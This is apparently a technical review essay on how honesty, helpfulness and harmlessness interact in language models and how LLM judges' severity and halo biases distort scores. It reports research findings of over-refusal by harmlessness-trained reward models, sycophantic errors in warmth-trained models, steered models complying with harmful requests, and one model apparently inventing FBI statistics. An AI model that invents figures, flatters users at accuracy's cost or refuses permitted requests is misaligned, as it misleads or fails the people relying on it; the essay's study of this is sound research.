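| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Two older methods of making models more truthful also made them comply more with harmful requests. This may not mean that honesty reduces harmlessness, even at the level of the model.

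However, the two criteria are measured on different questions, so no answer became dangerous because it was true. The model became more accurate about common misconceptions and also more willing to help with harmful requests. Accuracy and compliance also didn't rise in proportion. Raising the steering strength from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5 added about 3 points of accuracy each time, but compliance on AdvBench rose by 41 points in the first step and only 6 in the second. A threshold could explain this pattern, but so could a direct effect of the steering on refusals.

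Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that the two behaviours share parts of the model. They switched off attention heads, the components that carry information between words, one at a time. Several of the heads that contributed most to false answers also contributed to refusals. Suppressing 20 of these heads in the original model made it comply with far more harmful requests. This supports drawing a common cause of truthfulness and refusals inside the model rather than an arrow from T to S. A developer might therefore be able to improve one without losing the other. Mahmoud and colleagues report that a training method that protects the refusal-related features preserved both refusals and performance on other tasks.

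One of their examples raises a further doubt, that "truthful" steering may have made the model more willing to answer as well as, or instead of, more honest. The original model declines a question about race and crime, while the "truth-seeking" one answers with six crime rates that it attributes to the FBI. All six end in 44.6 or 44.9, which suggests that the model made them up.

### Training a model to be warm

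Another experiment changed the style of models' answers and measured their accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real chatbot conversations and rewrote each chatbot reply in a warmer tone, keeping its content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

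The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points for medical questions and 7.43 points on average. The gap was larger when users were upset. In one analysis, it was 6.8 points for plain questions and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The preprint states that warmth training creates a trade-off, but the version published in *Nature*, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), says only that it "can" do so. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary page of the same name (2026) gives the example of a user asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, whereas a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

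Retraining can change a model in many ways, so the controls matter more here than the headline figure:

- **Retraining in general.** Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies. Their error rates changed by between a 13-point fall and a 3-point rise, so the loss of accuracy was not an automatic result of retraining on these conversations.
- **Capability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of them.
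- **Length.** The warm answers were shorter, but the average effect was still 6.99 points after an adjustment for length.
- **Method.** Asking two models to be warm in the prompt also reduced accuracy, though less consistently.

The controls are good evidence for an arrow from warmth to honesty, in the sense of accuracy, at the level of the model. They don't show that helpfulness reduces honesty, because warmth is a style and differs from helpfulness. If users find warm answers more helpful, warmth training will raise U and lower T even if neither affects the other. A developer who saw only those two scores could easily mistake this for an arrow from U to T. The capability control also shows that a model's honesty can fall while its measured capability stays about the same.

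The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. When Mahmoud and colleagues made a model more truthful, its refusals collapsed. If truthfulness simply reduces refusals, we might expect the less truthful warm models to refuse more. But the comparison is weak, because a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has little room to refuse more. The warm models could also be more harmful even with unchanged refusals, since bad medical advice can hurt someone who never made a harmful request.

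### Training for helpfulness, harmlessness or both

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores its responses so that the chatbot can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on human preferences about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They then showed each model pairs of responses and checked whether it gave the better one a higher score. In one test, some of the requests deserved a refusal and others only looked as if they did:

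| Training | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when the model should respond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 52% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 51% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% | 75% |

The averages in the last column are calculated from the other two. The model trained for harmlessness almost always preferred a refusal, and the one trained for helpfulness almost always preferred an answer. As in the earlier example of 200 questions about medicines, the decision to refuse can explain most of the apparent conflict between U and S.

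Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that joint training often gives worse results than training for a single objective. On each half of this test, the jointly trained model does score worse than one of the specialists. But its average is far better than either specialist's, because it has learned something about which requests to refuse. The two objectives do conflict, but a gain for one doesn't always mean an equal loss for the other.

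Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the models. Switching off the neurons most active on harmlessness examples lowered the harmlessness model's accuracy by 12 points on average on harmlessness tasks and raised it slightly on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the corresponding neurons in the helpfulness model lowered its accuracy by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. They conclude that neurons serving one objective often reduce performance on the other.

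A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the damage may just have made the models' choices more random. In the test above, the harmlessness model's accuracy fell from 98.67% to 71% when it should refuse and rose from 5.76% to 33% when it should respond. The helpfulness model's accuracy rose from 11.51% to 27% when it should refuse and fell from 91.36% to 70% when it should respond. All four figures moved towards 50%, as we would expect from more random choices.

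A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. About half of the important neurons were the same in both kinds of model. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons from each specialist into the jointly trained model and recorded whether the two copies changed its accuracy in the same direction (+1) or opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks, it was −0.039, compared with +0.088, so the evidence for a conflict there is weak.

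This study intervenes on the choice of training objective. Its result supports the claim that training for U conflicts with training for S, but gives little evidence about whether making a particular response more useful would make it more dangerous. The reward models did not write responses, and they were small by present standards.

### Adding an honesty vector

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* comes closer to intervening on honesty and measuring the effect on all three criteria. The method trains one copy of a model to prefer good examples of a quality and another to prefer bad ones. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's gives a "preference vector", which a developer can add to a model without retraining it. The honesty examples concern how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge and expresses uncertainty.

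In the main test of honesty, the researchers added this vector to a small Llama model that already had other vectors. The changes below are differences between its reported scores before and after:

| Vectors already in the model | Honesty | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | +1.52 | +0.88 | −0.22 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and emotional support | +1.79 | −0.03 | −0.24 |

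The first row supports an arrow from T to U at the level of the model, but the second row doesn't, because honesty rose even more there while helpfulness hardly changed. The gain in helpfulness in the first row therefore can't depend on honesty alone. The examples used to build the honesty vector may have taught the model something else that users find helpful, and the emotional-support vector may have cancelled it out.

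Harmlessness fell by a similar amount in both rows. The fall is small next to the 5.86-point rise from adding the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors. It is only weak evidence for an arrow from honesty to harmlessness, because it comes from one model and the scores have no natural unit.

Vectors can also overlap. In this model, the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.38, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Adding one therefore adds a little of the other. If a developer adds the helpfulness vector and harmlessness rises, the overlap may have caused the rise, so the result doesn't show that making answers more helpful makes them more harmless.

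### Feedback between rounds of training

A developer who trains a model repeatedly may find that two criteria affect each other. Suppose one round of training makes a chatbot more helpful. Users reward its confident answers, including some false ones, and training on their ratings in the next round makes the chatbot less honest. In the round after that, its false claims lead users to make worse decisions, so it becomes less helpful.

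As in the statin example, a separate variable for each point in time, here numbered by round, keeps these effects from forming a loop:

U₁ → T₂ → U₃

U₁ → U₂ → U₃

The first line shows the effect through honesty, and the second shows how helpfulness carries over from one round to the next. Suppose 80% of a gain in helpfulness carries over each time, each extra point of helpfulness lowers honesty by 0.5 points in the next round, and each point of honesty adds 0.4 points of helpfulness in the round after that. The effect of U₁ on U₃ is then

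0.8 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.44

A gain of 10 points in the first round shrinks to 4.4 points by the third. Without the loss of honesty, it would have shrunk to 6.4.

Numbering the rounds partly restores the evidence that time order usually provides, because nothing in round 3 can affect round 1. But it doesn't rule out common causes. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth rose mainly during the first two passes through the training data, then levelled off. Even if accuracy had fallen only in the second pass, after much of the rise in warmth, the same training examples could have caused both changes at different speeds.

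To measure the feedback, the developer could start with several identical copies of the chatbot and give a random half of them the extra helpfulness training in round 1. All the copies would then go through the same later rounds, each with ratings of its own answers. To test whether part of the effect occurs through honesty, the developer could repeat the experiment and remove false answers from the ratings before round 2. If the explanation is right, honesty should no longer fall, and the advantage in round 3 should be close to 6.4 points instead of 4.4.

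## Separating the criteria from the judge that scores them

Even a careful editing experiment can suggest a false arrow if the judge's scores don't follow the criteria. Suppose an editor corrects the year of ibuprofen's discovery in an answer about back pain, and the judge's harmlessness score rises from 3 to 4 even though the reader is no safer. The correction made the answer more reliable in general, and the judge raised its scores on every criterion. The graph needs to include the judge to show this.

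### Adding the judge to the graph

Let t, u and s be the scores that a judge gives for honesty (T), helpfulness (U) and harmlessness (S). Each criterion has an arrow to its own score. The judge adds other causes:

- Severity, or how strictly the judge marks in general, affects all three scores.
- Halo also affects all three. T, U and S all influence the judge's overall impression, so a change in one criterion can move the scores for the others.
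- A taste for long answers or tidy formatting can raise the scores directly or by improving the impression.

In the example of the corrected year, T affected s through the judge's impression but left S unchanged. An evaluator who treated s as S would have drawn an arrow from T to S. Correcting the year can also serve as a control, because it makes the answer more honest without making anyone safer. If s rises after that correction, then part of any rise in s after correcting a dangerous claim probably also comes from the judge.

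A judge's tastes also change the correlations between criteria. In the earlier linear example with standardised criteria, let each score equal its criterion plus half of the judge's liking for the answer's style, where the liking also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the criteria. This adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of every score and to the covariance of every pair, so the correlation between T and S, for example, becomes (0.25 + 0.25) / 1.25 = 0.40:

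| Pair | Correlation of the criteria | Correlation of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| T and U | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| T and S | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| U and S | −0.10 | 0.12 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness now appear to be in slight harmony, although there is a slight trade-off between them. Adjusting for honesty now gives an effect of U on S of −0.19, instead of the correct −0.30 it gave when the scores equalled the criteria. The error occurs even though the evaluator has the right arrows and adjusts for the right variable.

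Severity, by contrast, doesn't change the correlations if one judge scores every response and is equally strict throughout, because all the scores shift together. It can change them when different judges score different responses. Suppose two unrelated criteria each have a standard deviation of 1, and two judges each score half of the responses. If one judge marks everything a point lower, the pooled scores correlate at 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20, because the responses scored by the stricter judge look worse on both criteria.

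### How much judges differ in severity

*LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered audit from August 2026, suggests that differences in severity can be large. Twelve language models scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. Yet all twelve correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, so a developer who chose a judge by that correlation would have learned nothing about its severity. On English essays, the standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among the models as among trained human raters.

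Updating a judge can change its severity too. Scores fell by 133 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. An evaluator who switched versions between two monthly tests could see scores drop on every criterion even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

The audit found that averaging repeated scores from the same judge made them steadier but not more accurate, since averaging removes random variation but leaves the judge's consistent biases in place. Random variation also weakens correlations, so removing it can strengthen the correlation due to halo.

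### Measuring halo

Scores for different skills can correlate because of the writer's real ability, so the audit used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the skill's difficulty. If the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, each score is 40 points above its prediction. Residual halo is the correlation between these differences across skills.

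Residual halo averaged .264 across the twelve model judges and ranged from .15 to .49. The audit compared the judges with trained people who had scored two sets of English essays. The people's residual halo was .00 to .07 on one set and .26 on the other, with a pooled value of .148. The judges' average was .116 higher than this pooled value, just over the margin of .10 set in advance.

However, the people and the models had scored different essays, in different languages, for different skills. In a later check, 11 of the models scored the same English essays as the people, on the same traits, and a single statistical model covered everyone:

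| Essays | Language-model judges | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 (median .19) | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 (median .37) | .53 and .59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, which reversed the earlier result. The audit still leaves the question open, partly because this check was not pre-registered and was run after the earlier result was known.

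The human figures also depend on which raters the statistical model includes. The same people had a residual halo of .00 to .26 when it included only human scores, and .36 to .59 when it also included the language models' scores. A plausible reason is that 11 of the 13 raters were now language models, so the estimate of each essay's quality followed their shared opinion. A person who liked an essay more than the language models did would score it above the prediction on every trait, which counts as halo even if that person judged each trait separately. If this explanation is right, the matched comparison favours the language models.

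None of these figures applies directly to T, U and S, because essay skills and safety criteria overlap in different ways. A judge may separate grammar from argument more easily than honesty from harmlessness.

### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric

The audit also tested a simple way to reduce halo, which was to have the judge score each skill in a separate request. Across the six cheaper models, the median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, with decreases in five of the six. This test was exploratory too. Some halo could easily remain, because the judge still reads the whole essay each time and the same fluent style can raise every score.

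*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared the two ways of judging in September 2026, using three inexpensive language models and 5,003 response-criterion pairs. The pairs came from seven benchmarks, and some of the responses were chatbot replies from HealthBench. The main conclusions about accuracy, cost and shared errors were the same whether the judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric.

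This doesn't contradict the audit, because halo can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a judge scores 100 responses and makes 20 mistakes about honesty and 20 about harmlessness. When it reads the whole rubric, both sets of mistakes might fall on the same 20 responses. When it reads one criterion at a time, they might be spread over 40. The judge is 80% accurate on each criterion either way, but only the overlapping mistakes make the criteria look related.

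Another remedy is to have a different judge score each criterion. In the linear example, where one judge's scores for T and S correlated at 0.40, two judges with unrelated tastes would produce a correlation of 0.20, slightly below the true 0.25 because each judge's taste now acts as noise. If their tastes correlated at 0.8, the scores would correlate at 0.36, so using two judges would remove little of the error.

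Judges seem to share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tested Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, while the expected rate for independent errors was 50.3%. Some of these apparent errors may reflect mistakes in the human labels, or conventions that the human raters followed but nobody told the judges about. Still, agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, even when their designs are very different.

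### How CARE looks for a hidden quality

A more elaborate approach is to have many judges score the same criterion and use the pattern of their agreement to separate quality from shared biases. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, developed such a method. Its graph has one hidden quality, a few hidden confounders such as a liking for long answers, and one observed score from each judge. For scores on a continuous scale, it has five steps:

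1. Calculate how the judges' scores vary together and invert the resulting covariance matrix. This gives the precision matrix, Θ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a zero in Θ means that two judges' scores are unrelated once we hold all the other judges' scores fixed.
2. Split Θ into two parts, so that Θ = D − L. D holds direct links between judges, perhaps because they are two versions of the same model. L holds the connections that run through hidden factors.
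3. Break L into separate patterns, its eigenvectors. Each pattern lists how strongly every judge responds to one hidden factor.
4. Decide which factor is quality.
5. Estimate the quality of each response, giving most weight to the judges that respond strongly to that factor.

The split in step 2 relies on two assumptions. D must be sparse, meaning that few pairs of judges have direct links, and L must have low rank, meaning that a few factors account for all of it. A direct link changes a single pair of judges, whereas a hidden factor leaves a trace across many pairs at once, so the two can usually be told apart. The method chooses D and L to minimise

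½‖Θ − (D − L)‖² + γ(‖D‖₁ + τ‖L‖∗)

The first term measures how badly D and L reproduce Θ. ‖D‖₁ adds up the sizes of the direct links, and ‖L‖∗ adds up the strengths of the hidden factors. Larger values of γ and τ penalise these sums more heavily, so the method favours explanations with fewer direct links and hidden factors.

Step 3 recovers the factors only up to sign and order. A factor that raises most judges' scores could be accuracy, or inaccuracy with the sign reversed. L also doesn't show which factor is "quality" and which is "length".

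Even this much requires the hidden factors to be independent, to differ in strength, and to affect the judges in patterns at right angles to each other. The last condition holds if, for example, each judge responds to only one factor. It fails badly if every judge responds to quality and length in the same proportions, and L then contains a single factor that blends the two. If quality and length are unrelated and have weights of 0.6 and 0.8, that blend would correlate more strongly with length than with quality.

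A second version of CARE handles discrete qualities, such as whether a comment is toxic. It divides the judges into three groups whose scores are independent given the hidden variables, then analyzes how the scores of all three groups vary together, which gives more information than analyzing judges in pairs. Someone still has to decide which of the recovered states means "good".

### When the strongest factor is not quality

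For step 4, Zhao and colleagues assume that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, so they choose the factor with the largest eigenvalue. This seems reasonable for a panel of competent judges, but the assumption can fail when most of them share a weakness.

Imagine ten judges scoring the accuracy of medical answers. Seven know little pharmacology and respond only to length, while the other three respond only to accuracy. Length and accuracy are unrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, as does the independent noise each judge adds. The eigenvalue of L is then 7/8 for length and 3/4 for accuracy, so the rule selects length.

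| Method | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average of the three accurate judges | 0.87 |
| Average of all ten judges | 0.36 |
| Strongest shared factor | 0 |

CARE has separated the two factors perfectly, but the final score is worse than a simple average because it uses the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail and suggest two alternatives. One is to prefer a factor that affects many judges about equally, but in this example that would again be length. The other is to compare the factors with a small set of human ratings, which would lead to accuracy as long as the raters knew some pharmacology.

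In tests on 12 datasets, with panels of 11 to 20 small language models, CARE usually did better than simpler methods. The version described above had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. Its largest reduction in error, 26.8% relative to majority voting, was on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. A simple average also did much better than majority voting there, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than the simple average's.

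The results on preferences were more mixed. On SHP, a collection of human preferences between responses, the same version of CARE chose the preferred response 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for majority voting. It also did slightly worse than majority voting on two other datasets about which response is better or safer. Either a wrongly chosen factor or a poor fit between the normal distribution and these judgements could explain this. The three-group version did better than majority voting on all three datasets. Zhao and colleagues used a validation set to choose γ and other settings, so the reported performance depends partly on human labels.

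### Changing what the judges should ignore

*VoirDire*, a later method that shares two authors with CARE, obtains the missing information from an intervention. The study proves that scores alone may not be enough to determine quality, even with unlimited data. For example, if two judges' scores are unrelated and equally variable, the first judge might measure accuracy and the second length, or the reverse, or both might measure a mixture. All three explanations predict the same scores. CARE rules out the mixtures if the factors can be assumed to differ in strength, but identifying one of them as quality still requires a separate justification.

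VoirDire gives the judges pairs of texts that differ in something they should ignore. A rewrite might add formatting or remove repetition while trying to keep every claim. The same judges score both texts, and the method proceeds as follows:

1. For each pair, list how much each judge's score changed. Call this list Δ.
2. Average ΔΔᵀ over all the pairs to get a matrix, G, that shows which judges react to the rewrites and which react together.
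3. Reduce the part of the scores that moves in those directions. If x is the list of judges' scores for a response, the corrected list is x − αGx/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G. Setting α to 0 leaves the scores alone, and setting it to 1 removes the most sensitive direction completely.
4. Choose weights for the judges that make the combined score vary a lot between responses but react little to the rewrites.

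In the example of the ten judges, the seven who respond to length would give higher scores to longer versions of the same answers, while the other three judges' scores would stay the same. VoirDire would remove most of what the seven judges' scores have in common. The agreement between the three accurate judges would then be the largest remaining source of variation, and those three would get most of the weight.

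Step 4 keeps a weaker form of CARE's assumption. It rewards any variation that the rewrites did not affect. If the seven judges also gave higher scores for a confident tone, and none of the rewrites changed the tone, VoirDire could still count confidence as accuracy.

VoirDire had a lower error than CARE on all six of its datasets with numerical ratings. Its largest improvement over the best existing method, in this case CARE, was in predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews, and by coincidence was also 26.8%. VoirDire beat the best existing method on five of six datasets of yes-or-no judgements or preferences, by up to 5.3 percentage points. The exception was detecting toxic comments, where CARE's accuracy was 74.7% and VoirDire's was 73.9%.

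These gains depend on human labels too, since the researchers used them to choose a few kinds of rewrite from the 12 to 53 candidates for each dataset. A more direct test used no quality labels. When emojis and decorative formatting were added to answers, the combined score moved by an average of 0.30 points on a 1-to-10 scale, compared with 0.42 for CARE and 0.51 for a simple average. For invented references, the average changes were 0.23, 0.29 and 0.33, respectively.

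The invented references show why an evaluator of T, U and S would need different rewrites for each criterion. A made-up source makes an answer less honest, so t should fall, and a method that prevents this makes the honesty score less accurate. Similarly, the 2021 definition of helpfulness includes conciseness, so cutting repetition may rightly raise u, but it shouldn't change t or s. *VoirDire* automatically checks that rewrites keep numbers and negations, but this doesn't guarantee that they preserve the answer's quality. A rewrite that dropped "ask a pharmacist first" could pass those checks and still make the answer less safe.

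### Setting up the scoring

Neither method separates criteria from one another, because each combines many judges' scores for a single quality. An evaluator could run either method separately for T, U and S, but a bias that remained in all three results would still make them correlate. How the evaluator collects the scores therefore matters at least as much as the method for combining them.

The same version of a judge should score all the responses in a comparison. When the judge changes, the evaluator can have both versions score a fixed set of responses. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

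Scoring one criterion per request is a sensible default. It requires more requests, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that the cost rises much less than the number of requests. The evaluator can also score a sample with the whole rubric at once. If t and s correlate more strongly when scored together, halo probably explains some of the extra correlation. If they don't, both ways of judging may still share the same bias.

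Even a few human scores are worth paying for. Using 10 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average severity reduced the typical error in the audit from 191 points to 167, and using 100 reduced it only a little further, to 160. This correction doesn't reduce halo, because subtracting a constant leaves correlations unchanged. The human scores can also help choose between CARE's factors. Ideally, different people would score different criteria, since trained raters can show halo too.

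Paired rewrites can show how much of a correlation comes from the judge's preference for a particular feature, such as length. Suppose that lengthening answers by one standard deviation, without changing their content, raises t by 0.3 points and s by 0.2. If length is unrelated to T and S and its effects are linear, it adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the covariance of the two scores. The evaluator can subtract that amount before using the scores to test an arrow between honesty and harmlessness.

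## Testing the whole graph against data

An editing experiment tests one arrow at a time. Evaluators can use scores they already have to test whether the experts were right to leave arrows out. Each missing arrow implies that two criteria are unrelated, either across all responses or among responses that match on certain other variables. If the scores for those two criteria are related anyway, there is a mistake in the graph or the scoring.

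### What a missing arrow predicts

Suppose the pharmacists settle on the chain T → U → S, in which false claims do harm only by leading readers to bad decisions. Suppose also that the criteria are standardised, all effects are linear and there are no hidden common causes. The only route from honesty to harmlessness then runs through helpfulness, so the correlations (r) must satisfy

r(T, S) = r(T, U) × r(U, S)

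If T and U correlate at 0.6, and U and S at 0.5, then T and S should correlate at 0.30. Instead, they correlate at 0.45 in a sample of 400 responses. The partial correlation, which is what remains between T and S at a fixed value of U, is

(0.45 − 0.30) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.22

With 400 responses, chance typically moves this figure by about 0.05, so the scores refute the chain under these assumptions.

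A correlation of 0.30 would not have confirmed the chain, because the Markov equivalent graphs S → U → T and T ← U → S also predict it. It also would not have ruled out a small direct effect. With 400 responses, an estimated partial correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.10, and the evaluator should report that range along with the result.

Adding an arrow from T to S would remove the prediction. This kind of test cannot refute a graph with an arrow between every pair of criteria, because such a graph implies no predictions of this kind. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists a graph's testable predictions, notes that graphs with fewer arrows generally imply more predictions.

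Large graphs can imply thousands of independencies, but most of these follow from a few others. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives an example with 35,787, of which only 11 need testing. If the graph has no hidden common causes, one need only check that each variable, at fixed values of its parents, is unrelated to the other variables it doesn't affect. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) points out that a failure in such a test shows exactly where the graph and the data disagree, which a single measure of overall fit does not.

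With stronger assumptions, even a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables can be tested. The method in *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016) predicts each variable from its parents and checks whether the prediction errors are independent of one another. It assumes that each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise, which poorly fits verdicts such as "met" and "not met".

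### How many failures are too many?

A graph with dozens of predictions will almost always fail some of them, because of chance, weak statistical tests or minor common causes that nobody recorded. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, therefore compare the experts' graph with shuffled versions of itself:

1. Count the predicted independencies that the data contradict.
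2. Keep the arrows where they are, move the variable names around at random, and count again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the share of shuffled graphs that do at least as well as the original. If it is above 5%, the test falsifies the experts' graph.

The result is informative only if few of the shuffled graphs make the same predictions as the original. Eulig and colleagues require this share to be at most 5% too.

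Eulig and colleagues tried the method on three real datasets with widely accepted graphs. The data contradicted 8% of the graph's predictions for signalling proteins in human cells, 22% for a network of online services and 50% for the fuel consumption of cars. An evaluator who insisted on no failures would have rejected all three graphs, even though each did significantly better than its shuffled versions. They also simulated experts who knew every arrow among 80% of the variables and guessed the other arrows. On average, the test falsified these experts' graphs on all three datasets.

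The method can't help with a graph of just T, U and S. Three names can be placed on a chain in six ways, and two of them, T → U → S and S → U → T, make the same prediction. Those two are 33% of the orderings, far above 5%. The share falls to 8% for a chain of four variables and to 1.7% for a chain of five. The method therefore suits larger graphs, such as one that splits honesty into accuracy and expressed confidence and adds question type and answer length. With only three criteria, the evaluator has to rely on the partial correlation.

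Eulig and colleagues report that simulated experts and graph-finding algorithms often fail to beat a shuffled graph, though they acknowledge that the test may seem easy. Passing it shows only that the names are in better places than chance would put them. Some arrows could still be missing or point the wrong way.

### Do the experts' claims fit together?

Experts who judge one pair of criteria at a time may give answers that are plausible separately but not together. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) proposes two ways to detect this.

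One way uses numerical claims. Suppose each pair of the criteria T, U and S correlates at 0.5, and the experts attribute each correlation entirely to a causal effect. They claim that raising T by one standard deviation raises both U and S by 0.5 standard deviations, and that raising U by one standard deviation raises S by 0.5. Each claim fully accounts for the correlation in its own pair.

To combine the claims, we first split up the effect of T on S. The route through U contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves a direct effect of 0.25. But T now affects both U and S, which adds to their correlation:

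0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

The observed correlation is 0.5. The claims can all be true only if a hidden common cause happens to lower it by exactly 0.125.

Jahn and Janzing argue that such a coincidence is implausible. Looking at two criteria alone hides the influence of the third, so pairwise claims should normally leave more correlation unexplained than a model of all three. To calculate their compatibility score, they square the unexplained correlation for each pair, add up the squares, and subtract the same total for the combined model. Here the score is 0 − 0.125² = −0.016, and a negative score is evidence against the claims.

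If the experts reduce the effect of U on S to 1/3, the combined model explains all three correlations, and the score rises to +0.028. However, a positive score does not prove that the graph is correct. Because the three correlations are equal, the experts could put the criteria in any other causal order, adjust the effects to match, and get the same score.

Jahn and Janzing tested language models' claims about seven national statistics, including literacy, income and life expectancy. More capable models tended to score higher, but many models scored below zero, even though randomly chosen effects scored above zero on average.

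The other method needs no data. It counts how many yes-or-no claims about effects and common causes would have to change for all of them to fit a single graph. For example, an expert might say that T affects U, that U affects S, and that T does not affect S. If "affects" includes indirect effects, one of these answers must be wrong, unless two effects cancel out. The pharmacists' question was only about direct effects, so these answers would be consistent. To use this method, the evaluator would also have to ask about total effects.

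A good result on this check can also be uninformative. Only one of the graphs that Jahn and Janzing obtained from language models needed no changes, and it contained every possible link.

### A causal graph of language models' values

The closest published test of a whole graph concerns general values, not T, U and S. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* takes 17 values, such as empathy, achievement and social cynicism, from a collection of questionnaires called ValueBench. It puts the questions to two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT.

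To vary the answers, the researchers gave each model either no role or one of 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type. They also amplified one of 25 features of the model's internal activity a hundredfold. They had found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into patterns. The 101 × 25 combinations gave 2,525 records per model, each with a score for every value.

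The researchers then ran the PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the pair is unrelated once some set of other variables is accounted for. It then uses colliders to direct as many of the remaining links as it can. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a reference graph based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite.

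The test used 25 new roles and questions that had played no part in building the learned graph. Whenever steering changed a value, the researchers recorded how often the values downstream of it in each graph also changed (expected changes) and how often the remaining values did (unexpected changes):

| Model and steering | Expected, learned graph | Expected, GPT-4o's graph | Unexpected, learned graph | Unexpected, GPT-4o's graph |
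|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Gemma, features | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Llama, roles | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama, features | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

In all four tests, the values that the learned graph predicted would change were more likely to change than the others. The gap was 28 percentage points for Llama with features, but only 6 to 13 points in the other three tests.

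GPT-4o's graph did worse than that. The values it marked as downstream changed 5 to 10 points less often than the others. The researchers conclude that the models' values have a different structure from human ones. They may be right, but the reference graph is weak evidence for it. Schwartz's circle shows which values are compatible but not which ones cause others, so GPT-4o had to supply the arrows itself. The prompt also asked it to include as many relevant causal relationships as possible, which may have led it to add doubtful ones.

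The test also provides little evidence about the direction of the learned arrows. It counts any change in a value, up or down, and a role can affect many values directly. An invented engineer might score higher than an invented priest on theoretical interests and lower on religious ones, even if neither value affects the other. The roles and features are therefore common causes of the values. The PC algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes, but it was given only the value scores. The learned graph may largely reflect which values tend to change together. If so, a developer could use it to anticipate side effects, but not to work out how to prevent them.

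Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. No direct replication on newer models seems to have appeared by autumn 2026, but two related studies came out that September.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared Schwartz's circle with the directions in a model's internal activity that steer it towards each of 20 values. With the best method, directions for compatible values tended to be more alike. The rank correlation with the circle was 0.51 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.33 for the version trained to follow instructions. Directions optimised for their effect on the model's output showed no significant match with the circle, so the resemblance depends partly on how researchers extract the directions. These similarities don't show which value influences which, so they can't confirm or refute the arrows in the earlier graph.

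In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered a small Llama model towards one of four values in answers about climate change. Judges compared steered and unsteered answers on all four values. The steered answer won 55.2% of comparisons on the intended value and 49.4% on the others, where 50% would mean no change. After a correction for overlap between the steering directions, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The correction widened the gap mainly by reducing the emphasis on the other values.

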